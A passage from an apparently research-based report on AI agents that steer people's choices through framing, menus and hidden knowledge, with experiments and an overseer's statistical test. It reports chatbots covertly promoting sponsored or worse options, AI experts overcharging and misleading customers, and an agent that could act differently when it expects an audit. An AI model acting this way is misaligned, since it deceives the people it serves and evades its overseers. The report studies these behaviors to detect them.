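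In an invented example, each agent screens the same 100 suppliers, 20 of which will fail within a year. The careful agent drops exactly those 20. The commission agent drops 32 firms that pay no fee, including 12 that will fail, since firms in trouble are less able to afford the fee. The habitual agent drops 30 young firms, 10 of which will fail.

| Agent | Firms dropped | Share of dropped firms that fail | Share of listed firms that fail |
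|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Commission | 32 | 38% | 12% |
| Habitual | 30 | 33% | 14% |

All three lists correlate with outcomes. An auditor who saw that the firms the commission agent dropped failed three times as often as those it listed might think the agent was protecting the manager. The careful agent, which really is protecting the manager, has the list that matches outcomes most closely. Evidence that an AI's offers reflect hidden knowledge therefore supports only the knowledge condition, not exploitation.

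The agents differ in what would have to change for them to list Calder again. Only the careful agent would list it if its finances recovered, only the commission agent if it began paying the fee, and only the habitual agent if it were thirty years old.

Ordinary records contain little of this information, because the motives usually lead to the same choices. The careful agent and the commission agent treat 72 of the 100 suppliers alike. They disagree only about the 8 failing firms that pay the fee and the 20 sound firms that don't.

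The commission agent also leaves the manager better off than no advice would. A supplier picked at random fails 20% of the time, and one picked from the agent's list fails 12%. To call this exploitation, an auditor has to compare that list with the failure-free list the same agent could have offered if it had used its records to benefit the manager.

### When the AI knows nothing special

If the knowledge condition fails, the offer may still be poor, but the chooser has no secret to uncover, and making the AI disclose its predictions wouldn't help.

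One objection is that words chosen without knowing the facts can still change what people believe. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who picks a general message, such as a brand's slogan, before learning anything about a particular product. The message shifts the receiver's starting belief, whether or not it should. The sender then learns the facts and sends signals according to a rule that the receiver knows.

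Suppose half of all suppliers are sound, and the manager approves a supplier only if they think it is at least 75% likely to be sound. An agent that wants approvals recommends every sound supplier and as many failing ones as it can without losing the manager's approval. If the manager correctly believes at the start that 50% of suppliers are sound, the agent can recommend a third of the failing ones. If the heading "our vetted partners" raises that starting belief to 60%, the agent can recommend half of the failing ones. The manager then thinks that three in four recommended suppliers are sound, when the true figure is two in three.

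The agent uses the same heading whatever it knows, so the manager can't learn anything about the supplier from it. A heading that raised the manager's belief to 75% would get every supplier approved, and the agent would need to know only how managers react to headings. This manipulation requires no private knowledge of the options, so it falls outside the definition of strategic framing. An overseer would have to look for it by testing wordings on people.

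A small error can make this choice of words fail if the rule for recommendations is already fixed. If the heading raised the belief to 59% instead of 60%, the manager would put a recommended supplier's chance of being sound at 74% and reject every recommendation. Dütting and colleagues prove that small errors matter much less when the sender can adjust the wording and the rule together. They used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to search for wordings and to estimate what receivers would believe, so the search can be automated.

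### When the aims agree

If the AI's objective matches the chooser's, its hidden knowledge works in the chooser's favor, and a short list with no explanation may be what a busy manager needs. An AI with a different aim doesn't necessarily harm the chooser. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) gives the example of life insurance. Many working-age people buy too little of it, so when brokers push policies that look more attractive without being worth more, their customers may still end up better off.

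Nobody can observe an AI's aim directly, and good advice doesn't prove that the aim is good. In *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), an AI recommends its favorite option from its own understanding of the menu, which may differ from the real menu. The only restriction is that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the AI's version.

Suppose the agent always recommends Arden when Arden is available, and the manager agrees with every recommendation. The agent may rank Arden above Calder, as the manager does. Or it may rank Calder higher but fail to recognize Calder as a bearings supplier. If an update corrected that mistake, the agent could start recommending Calder with no change in its preferences. Kops and Tsakas show that if the agent picks Calder from a short list and switches to Arden when someone adds names to that list, it must have considered both and preferred Arden.

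### When someone else sets the terms

An agent without control can only comment on options that the manager found elsewhere. The manager can then ignore the comment and still choose any of them.

Control is rarely complete, though. The software company writes the commission rule, suppliers decide whether to pay, and the agent applies the rule to a list that the manager may add to. Partial control is enough for strategic framing if it can change the choice. In Heidhues and colleagues' main model, the intermediary decides only which one of many products the customer sees. It can't set prices or stop the customer from refusing, but Heidhues and colleagues find no upper limit on the harm it can do.

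An AI that doesn't control the menu can also strengthen the menu's effect on people's choices. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, with 3,793 British and American adults. They chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than the bundle at the same price. The decoy made people more likely to choose the bundle if they had to consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, but not if they had no AI help.

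The chatbot wasn't set up to sell anything. In user tests, it sometimes advised people against the bundle when there was no decoy. When there was one, it identified the trick but recommended the bundle anyway. It also corrected other mistakes. Without the chatbot, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep a worse meeting room after a large non-refundable payment than after a small one, and with it the difference was 16 points. About 30% of the people who had to use the chatbot dropped out, compared with 6% of those without it, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

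### What people learn from wording, defaults and menus

If the chooser infers everything the AI knows, the AI can't mislead them. It can still use its control over the options to get terms that favor it, as Romer and Rosenthal's budget setter did with fully informed voters. Inference can be incomplete because the terms reveal nothing, as in pooling, where the AI offers the same terms whatever it knows, or because the chooser misses what the terms reveal. People learn a lot from how others present a choice, often without noticing, which is the case against making incomplete inference a condition for exploitation.

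"On time 90% of the time" and "late 10% of the time" describe the same supplier, but a speaker may be more likely to mention lateness when a supplier is late more often than most. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two descriptions information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them, so two logically equivalent statements can fail to be information equivalent.

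Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes several experiments on how speakers choose descriptions. In one, people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white side. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. A listener who thought both dice equally likely and heard a report of three blacks should therefore infer a 70% chance (83/(83 + 36)) that the die had one black side.

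In another experiment, people started with a full cup and an empty one. They were asked to pour water from one into the other, then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Their later answers showed that they hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

A speaker's wording can reveal what they want as well as what they know. In a third experiment, people compared a program certain to save 200 of 600 lives with a gamble that would save either everyone or no one, then described both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A chooser might therefore learn something about an adviser's aim from the adviser's wording, although Sher and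 McKenzie call these results preliminary.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences change people's judgments. They told students about a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated him 4.93 when the wording was "made" and 3.42 when it was "missed". In a separate group, those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.

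The experimenters passed each guess to another student, who saw the player described both ways. These students rated the player at 5.50 if the guess they received came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". Inference alone therefore produced a framing effect, about half the usual size in standardized terms. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, as expected if they have less to learn from the wording.

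Defaults can work in the same way. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. It found that people tend to stay with a default partly because the choice of default can reveal what policymakers think. People also stay because changing a default takes time and thought.

Customers can even learn from which products a seller offers. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) considers people who know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. Someone with average needs who sees three pumps can sensibly pick the middle one. A seller can take advantage of this by adding an expensive pump that few people need. The new pump may lose money, but it makes the next most expensive one look like the right choice for an ordinary factory.

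A shorter menu can also help people who don't know what they need. Suppose a basic repair plan is best for 60% of factories, a standard plan for 30% and a full plan for 10%, and sellers introduce the most popular plans first. A manager who picks at random gets the right plan 60% of the time when only the basic plan is on sale, 45% of the time with two plans and 33% with all three. So leaving options out isn't by itself a sign of exploitation, and buying less from a longer menu may be rational.

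*The Role of Inference in Context Effects* measured how much of this kind of behavior comes from inference. The experimenters asked people where they thought the available products fell on a range from cheap and basic to expensive and good. They then calculated how much those beliefs alone would shift people's choices when the menu changed, and found that inference accounted for about two-thirds of the average effect.

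These findings weaken the fourth condition only if the AI presents options for the same reasons that people do. Suppose an AI always described a result of three blacks and three whites by the number of blacks. A listener should learn nothing from this and stay at 50%, but one used to human speakers would move to 70%. An agent that describes every supplier by its on-time rate could exploit the same habit, since the manager would hear a recommendation each time. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* leaves open how flexibly listeners adjust to different speakers.

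### When people infer too little

People are worse at noticing what is missing than what is present. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument in a simple game where a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders, on average, correctly anticipated this mistake, and their beliefs about what receivers would do strongly predicted how much they withheld.

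Heidhues and colleagues analyze an intermediary that earns a commission on each sale and can target customers' mistakes about a product's value. They model a customer's impression of a product as its true value plus an error. An intermediary that knows the true values can recommend something the customer will value, but one that knows only the errors recommends whatever the customer overestimates most.

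Suppose the manager never overestimates a product's value by more than $300, and the agent has enough products to always find one that the manager overestimates by nearly that much. A manager who understands this can subtract $300 from each estimate and judge the products more accurately than before, while one who doesn't may buy things worth almost $300 less than they cost. Whether the steering helps or hurts people can therefore depend on whether they understand it, much as Brunnermeier and colleagues' insurer earned more from gullible customers than from rational ones.

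The harm from steering depends on how people would buy without it. Weak steering towards mistakes can help customers whose purchases are good on average, because it mostly removes products they would have wrongly refused. Strong steering hurts anyone who was usually right to refuse. Heidhues and colleagues think that much online steering is of this strong, mistake-based kind. Their evidence is indirect. Such steering is less profitable when customers are rational, so its heavy use suggests that many aren't.

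### Whether intent is needed

None of the four conditions requires a plan to deceive. The AI's aim is whatever objective its offers serve, and training or routine testing can produce one without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company shows half its customers a repair plan with the inspection fee on page one and the other half the same plan with the fee on page three. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second buy it, the sales software keeps the second version and tests another change. The plan is no better, and the extra buyers probably missed the fee. Heidhues and colleagues classify both this kind of experiment, known as an A/B test, and steering by many machine-learning algorithms as steering based on mistakes. But a clearer description could also raise sales, by correcting customers' underestimate of the plan's value, and the company couldn't tell from sales figures alone which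 had happened.

Training an AI on people's approval has a similar weakness, because people approve what looks good at the time. Suppose the average repair plan costs the factory $2,000 more than it is worth, and the manager's errors in valuing plans vary as widely as the plans' true values. If both follow a bell curve, we should expect half of any apparent advantage over the average plan to be error. A plan that looks like a gain of $1,000 seems $3,000 better than average but is on average only $1,500 better, so it loses the factory $500. A plan has to look like a gain of $2,000 to break even.

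An AI rewarded for each approval would have reason to offer plans that look like a gain of $1,000. In an example with the same proportions from Heidhues and colleagues, customers do worst when the intermediary screens out exactly the products they would have refused. If prices are fixed, more selective steering eventually helps customers, because the products that look best are good enough to outweigh the error. If the intermediary can also raise prices to match what customers think a product is worth, customers lose again. Collecting approval a year later, when the manager knows how the plan turned out, would remove much of the problem.

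How to classify the habitual agent also depends on its training. If it favors old firms because they appear more often in its training text, the habit is an unintended bias that serves nobody. But if listing old firms earned more fees during training, the habit serves the same aim as the commission agent's rule, even if the habitual agent never considers fees. An auditor would need to know what the training rewarded as well as what the agent now does.

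Intent affects how well past behavior predicts future behavior. An agent that reasons about fees could list Calder when it expects an audit and drop it afterwards. An agent acting from fixed habit would omit Calder whether or not it expected an audit, unless training had also rewarded it for behaving differently under observation.

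## Experiments on AI systems that steer choices

Researchers have mostly studied steering by telling a chatbot which option to promote and counting how many people then choose it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports such an experiment with 2,012 American ebook readers. Each reader picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

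The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could tell which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
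| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and most of the effect came from how the chatbot described the books. When instructed to persuade, the models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and added caveats to the others far more often. They rarely made up facts. Sponsored sales were more likely in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives, but the experiment did not control when this happened, so it may not have caused the sales.

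The warning and labels didn't reduce sponsored choices by a statistically significant amount. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect, since the margin of error runs from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different people. Still, more than half of those who saw the labels chose a sponsored book.

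Without labels, only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favored. Instructions to be secretive made the chatbot less persuasive and its steering harder to detect.

The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. The sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches the chatbot retrieved for each request, so it should have suited the reader about as well as the other four. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 instead of their book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. After people learned about the promotion, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

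An earlier experiment found a similar effect with a weaker model. In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 chatbot and then make a hypothetical purchase (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). When the chatbot promoted *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of people chose it, compared with 34% when the chatbot promoted the other novel. About 39% didn't notice the steering, a much smaller share than in the 2026 study, perhaps because the instructions had told them that the chatbot worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

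### Promoting the better or the worse fund

To measure harm, an experiment needs an option that is worse for everybody. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) created one at the University of Bayreuth for *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

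Which provider is better depends only on the amount invested, because the fund's performance multiplies what is left after each provider's fees equally. For someone investing 45 units per period, A's fees leave the equivalent of 43 × 0.91, or 39.1 units, and B's leave 39 × 0.97, or 37.8. For someone investing 100, A's leave 89.2 and B's leave 91.2.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The others first talked to an adviser that had either instructions or a financial reason to promote one of the two providers. The table gives the share of them who then chose the better provider.

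| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| AI chatbot supplied by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, promoted the better provider, it raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points, eliminating about two-thirds of the mistakes people made on their own. When it promoted the worse provider, it cut that share by 29.3 points, overturning nearly half of their correct choices. In a smaller test with 200 investors and people who said they were professional financial advisers, the gap between human and AI advice was narrower but didn't close.

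Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest made no measurable difference. They knew their choice affected a bonus for the bank but not which provider paid it, so, like the factory manager, they couldn't tell which way to correct the advice. Naming the provider might have worked better, though the labels in the book experiment named the sponsored products and had little effect.

Investors could see both fees and could have done the calculation themselves, but the chatbot was much better at it. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model which provider was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. So the chatbot could exploit people's difficulty with arithmetic without knowing any fact they didn't. The stakes were small, with average earnings of £4.46, and people may check the fees more carefully when choosing a pension.

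### Steering with a question

An assistant can influence a recommendation through the questions it asks beforehand. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. GPT-6 Sol saw two products and asked the shopper one question. The shopper answered truthfully, and a separate recommender then chose a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

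In one of Li's examples, headphones A score 9 on one quality and 4 on comfort, while headphones B score 4 and 10. Both score 6 on battery life. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares mostly about the first quality may still truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then honestly follows that answer and picks B, although Li's formula values A at 0.760 for that shopper and B at only 0.525.

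Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. This rose to 70% when GPT-6 Sol was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The change left 12 of the simulated shoppers with a worse product and none with a better one. There was no change when the model was told only that the platform would benefit from one product and was asked to stay helpful.

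The 40 cases are 20 situations, each run twice with the sponsorship switched, and all use much the same pattern of scores. Li invented the shoppers' preferences and told the model which kind of question to ask. The test therefore shows that a single question can steer a recommendation, but not that shopping assistants do this to real people.

A theoretical paper, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth's *Controlling the Conversation* (2026), explains how even a simple question can let an assistant steer a user's choice. In its model, users can judge a single item exactly but a group only by its average. The assistant knows what it gains from each item but nothing about the user's tastes. Suppose four pumps are worth 5, 10, 1 and 1 to a manager, and the assistant earns most from the first. It shows the manager that pump and asks, "Do you want this one, or something else?" The other three are worth 4 on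 average, so the manager takes the pump worth 5 and never finds the one worth 10.

### Asking for a comparison table

People can sometimes undo the steering with a request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant had instructions to favor sponsored airlines. A simulated customer flying to Mumbai could choose a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. The replication used ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

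The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the customer's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and 0% for the OpenAI models, and the highest rate for any model was 8%. By comparison, when the travel company's instructions told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%.

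The table may not account for the whole drop, because the sentence requesting it also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Giving this rule without asking for a table cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. How often models recommend the expensive flight is also uncertain, since three AI graders reading the same replies from the downloadable models put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. By all three graders' ratings, the request for a table nearly eliminated these recommendations.

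Harmful products were the exception. When a customer described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues didn't try the table request here. They argue that it wouldn't help, because somebody in financial distress can't shop around, and that only safety training can prevent such promotion.

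The remedy also depends on the table including the important facts. A fare twice as high is obvious once both fares are side by side. In the bearings example, however, the cheapest supplier, Calder, is the one about to fail. A table of prices and delivery dates would make Calder look best, and a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable supplier would select it. The manager would have to ask for a column on each supplier's finances, and the agent would have to fill it in honestly.

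### Experiments where the AI has private facts

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the incentive or the steering method into the model's instructions. The models had an option to promote, but little information about the options' outcomes that a person couldn't have looked up or calculated. The results therefore show that AI systems can steer people who don't recognize the steering, but provide much less evidence about how a system would use information that people can't get themselves.

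No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate an AI's use of private information to shape people's options. Such an experiment would have to compare the same system, pursuing the same aim, with and without information about how the options will turn out. The system would have to be free to set the prices, menu or proposal, and the chooser would have to be unable to check that information. Several experiments meet some of these requirements.

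In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play an expert who knew whether each customer had a big problem or a small one. The customers didn't know. The expert could supply a cheap treatment, which fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which fixed both. When no rules prevented it, GPT-5.1 always planned to supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. It did so even without instructions to maximize its own payoff, although the prompt did ask it to find a strategy for the game. Instructions to maximize the combined payoff of expert and customer almost eliminated the cheating.

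The customers in that study were also AI agents. In a single round without rules, they stayed away from the dishonest experts. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers went to an expert, but the cheating continued. However, the experts posted their prices before diagnosing anybody, so the prices couldn't reveal or hide a diagnosis. The experts used their private knowledge only after the customer had committed to them.

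Human customers did badly with AI experts in an earlier version of this market. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), people chose among experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to care only about the expert's earnings. Without rules, between 44% and 50% of customers used the AI experts, compared with 66% for human experts. Each group of four customers earned a total of 3.58 in the basic AI version and 7.4 with human experts, and would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market.

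In one of Erlei's versions, experts had to charge for the treatment they supplied, and Claude, which had seen data from earlier markets between humans, set misleading prices. It charged 4 for the cheap treatment, which cost it 2, and 8 for the expensive one, which cost it 6. Its profit was the same on both, so customers had reason to expect honest treatment, which would have earned them 4 on average. Claude supplied the cheap treatment every time, so they earned 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying away. About 67% of customers chose an AI expert in this version, as many as chose a human one. However, the prices misled customers about what Claude would do rather than about something it had already learned, and Claude gained nothing extra from cheating.

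*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store in which GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. Sellers secretly choose a product's quality before advertising it as high or low, and the advertised quality fixes the price. A seller who advertises a poor product as good therefore makes the same offer as an honest seller of good products, which is known as pooling.

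Lei and colleagues found that sellers misrepresented quality when customer ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could attach a warrant, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. In an invented example, a good product sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, while a poor one costs 2. Selling the poor product as good earns 8 instead of 4, but losing a deposit of 5 would cut that profit to 3. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers also found that warrants reduced cheating. Neither experiment shows how being informed changes a seller's behavior, because a seller who chooses the quality always knows it. The sellers also lied outright, but options can be framed strategically without lying.

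Only bargaining experiments have varied what the AI knows while it sets a price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over ten everyday goods, such as rice and soap. Each agent had a limit, the highest price the buyer could pay or the lowest the seller could accept. In some trials, one agent also knew its opponent's limit, while the opponent knew only a range. The agents made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. They struck a deal if the buyer's bid reached or exceeded the seller's asking price, and the final price was halfway between the two.

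Economic theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the gains from trade, which here means the gap between the two limits. With all five models, the informed side got less than half.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
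| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The uninformed agents did better because they made bolder opening offers. In about two-thirds of trials, they opened with a price that the other side couldn't accept, while informed agents opened more softly and gave more ground. The informed agents tried to mislead, but this didn't get them better prices. In one trial, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, an AI judge rated informed agents close to 1, meaning misleading but technically true.

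*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar pattern when AI negotiators learn about the other side's preferences. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and left the seller slightly worse off. The negotiators could describe the other side's priorities fairly accurately but didn't use this knowledge to get better deals for themselves.

These results are weak evidence about the purchasing agent. Knowing how much a buyer can pay differs from knowing that a supplier will fail, and bargaining against another AI differs from writing a list for a busy manager. Models that fail to profit from information may also learn to do so with training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its bargaining profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the outcome favored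 the seller and the two sides' combined gains fell.

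## Signs of hidden knowledge in records of offers

In the bargaining experiments, the researchers could choose what each agent knew. An overseer is a person or body that checks an AI system's offers on behalf of the people who choose among them. Overseers often have only a record of the offers, the information that was public at the time and the outcomes.

The basic test of such a record is whether the offers predict the outcomes among cases with the same public facts. They shouldn't if the system has no private information, because it can then base its offers only on public facts and chance. If the suppliers that the purchasing agent drops go bankrupt more often than the ones it lists, even though the public facts about both groups are the same, the agent probably had private information.

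Few suppliers have identical records, so the overseer uses two statistical models instead. One predicts from the public facts which suppliers the agent will list, and the other predicts from the same facts which will fail. The overseer then checks whether the suppliers that the agent unexpectedly dropped failed more often than the second model predicted. Statisticians call the correlation between the two models' errors a partial correlation. If the agent has no private information, this correlation should be zero apart from chance.

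The test can distinguish the three agents that screened the same 100 suppliers. The habitual agent drops every young firm, so its choices no longer predict failure once the overseer compares young firms only with each other. The commission agent's choices also stop predicting failure when the overseer compares firms with the same fee status, which requires knowing which firms pay the fee. The careful agent's choices still separate failing firms from sound ones of the same age and fee status, so the test flags only this agent, which is the one helping the manager.

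For an overseer to tell whether an agent used hidden knowledge, the record must contain every public fact the agent could have used, and nothing that became public later. If a newspaper reported a fire at Calder's plant and the record doesn't mention it, an agent that merely read the newspaper will seem to have secret knowledge. But if the record includes a cut in Calder's credit rating that came a month after the agent dropped Calder, the cut will seem to explain Calder's failure, and the results won't show the agent's foresight.

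Second, the offer must not cause the outcome. An agent that advises hundreds of factories could bankrupt Calder by leaving it off every list. The overseer can partly avoid this problem by checking whether the lists predict facts they couldn't have changed, such as debts Calder already had that came to light later.

### The same test in insurance

This test is modelled on one in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000), where the customers might have the private information. If drivers know about risks that the insurer can't see, those who buy more cover should have more accidents than the public facts predict. Chiappori and Salanié were surprised to find almost no such correlation in French car insurance data.

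Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, used the same data to study 6,333 people who had held a license for a year or less. Of the 3,998 with only the compulsory cover, 7.6% made a claim for an accident that was their fault, compared with 5.7% of the 2,335 with comprehensive cover. That gap would pass an ordinary significance test, but it almost disappeared after the economists accounted for factors such as the driver's age and job and the type of car.

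The original analysis used about fifty public variables, although the eight facts insurers considered most important can combine in more than two million ways. Maliar and Salanié used a neural network to search for combinations that mattered. It predicted cover and claims much better than the older method, but the correlation stayed near zero. They found no evidence of a positive correlation in any reasonably large group of drivers.

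Other data have given a different result. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, extended the test to more kinds of market and found a positive correlation in a French dataset. The cause may not be private information, because people with more cover may drive less carefully, which would break the second condition.

A result of zero is also ambiguous, because opposite effects can cancel out. Brunnermeier and colleagues point to research on very cautious people, who buy more insurance although they are less likely to need it. In the records, their purchases could offset those of people who buy more because they know they are a bad risk. An AI agent could produce a similar cancellation by moving failing suppliers up the list for managers who never check and down for those who do. The overseer therefore has to run the test within groups of customers as well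 as across all of them.

### How many records the test needs

The number of cases depends on how strongly the offers reflect the hidden knowledge. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of flagging a system that knows nothing and asks for an 80% chance of catching one that does. The usual approximation for a partial correlation r is:

Cases needed = 3 + k + (2.80 / artanh r)²

k is the number of public variables that the overseer controls for, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. When r is small, artanh(r) is almost equal to r. The table leaves out k, and its examples of what each correlation means assume that the agent lists half of a group of similar suppliers and that 20% of the group fail.

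| Partial correlation | Listed suppliers that fail | Dropped suppliers that fail | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 22% | about 3,137 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 24% | about 782 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 32% | about 85 |

These have to be separate cases. If Calder appears on fifty lists and then fails, the overseer has learned about only one bankruptcy. A single factory might need decades to collect data on 782 suppliers, while the company that sells the agent to hundreds of factories could do it in a year.

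Even with enough cases, the test will produce many false positives if few agents use private information. If 10 out of 100 agents use it, the test would catch 8 of them but also flag 4 or 5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the flagged agents would be false positives.

### A simulated market with one informed dealer

*Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests which features of a quote change as a dealer learns more, by training software dealers to trade against one another. In the main version, three dealers play a game of 200 steps. At each step they all see the market price, and each posts a bid below it and an ask above it.

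A hidden state determines whether most customers are buying or selling, and it has an 80% chance of staying the same from one step to the next. When most are buying, an average of about 2.5 buy orders and 0.9 sell orders arrive per step, and the price then rises by 0.78 on average. A dealer who sells to these buyers therefore sells just before a rise. One dealer gets a private signal about the hidden state at every step. The others get no signal but can see the informed dealer's past quotes.

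Orders go to dealers by a weighted lottery, so a better price attracts more orders but not all of them. The dealers also compete with a fixed background quote that represents the rest of the market. They earn the difference between their quote and the market price on each trade, gain or lose when the value of their holdings changes, and incur a penalty for holding a large position.

Each dealer had its own neural network and learned by trial and error over ten million steps, with its own profit as the reward. Oberle and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each level of signal accuracy and tested the dealers from each run over 1,000 games. They had first checked the learning method on a market with one dealer, where they could calculate the best strategy exactly. The trained dealer earned 94% to 96% of the maximum.

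The table shows the results as the signal improved. Skew is the bid's distance from the market price minus the ask's distance. A negative correlation between skew and the hidden state means the dealer moves its bid closer to the market price when buyers dominate, to buy before the price rises.

| How often the signal is right | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed dealer's spread | 2.564 | 2.544 | 2.447 | 2.290 |
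| Rivals' spread | 2.616 | 2.619 | 2.611 | 2.586 |
| Informed dealer's skew: correlation with hidden state | −0.064 | −0.202 | −0.464 | −0.807 |
| Rivals' skew: correlation with hidden state | −0.051 | −0.057 | −0.120 | −0.235 |
| Informed dealer's payoff | 46.9 | 51.6 | 66.0 | 94.5 |
| Rivals' payoff | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 39.3 |

The informed dealer's payoff doubled and its spread narrowed by 11%, while its rivals' spreads changed by about 1%. Oberle and colleagues could rule out a change in the rivals' spreads larger than half the smallest step the dealers could take. By contrast, better-informed customers make dealers widen their spreads in Glosten and Milgrom's market, and Calcagno and Lovo predict that an informed dealer's rivals will quote more cautiously.

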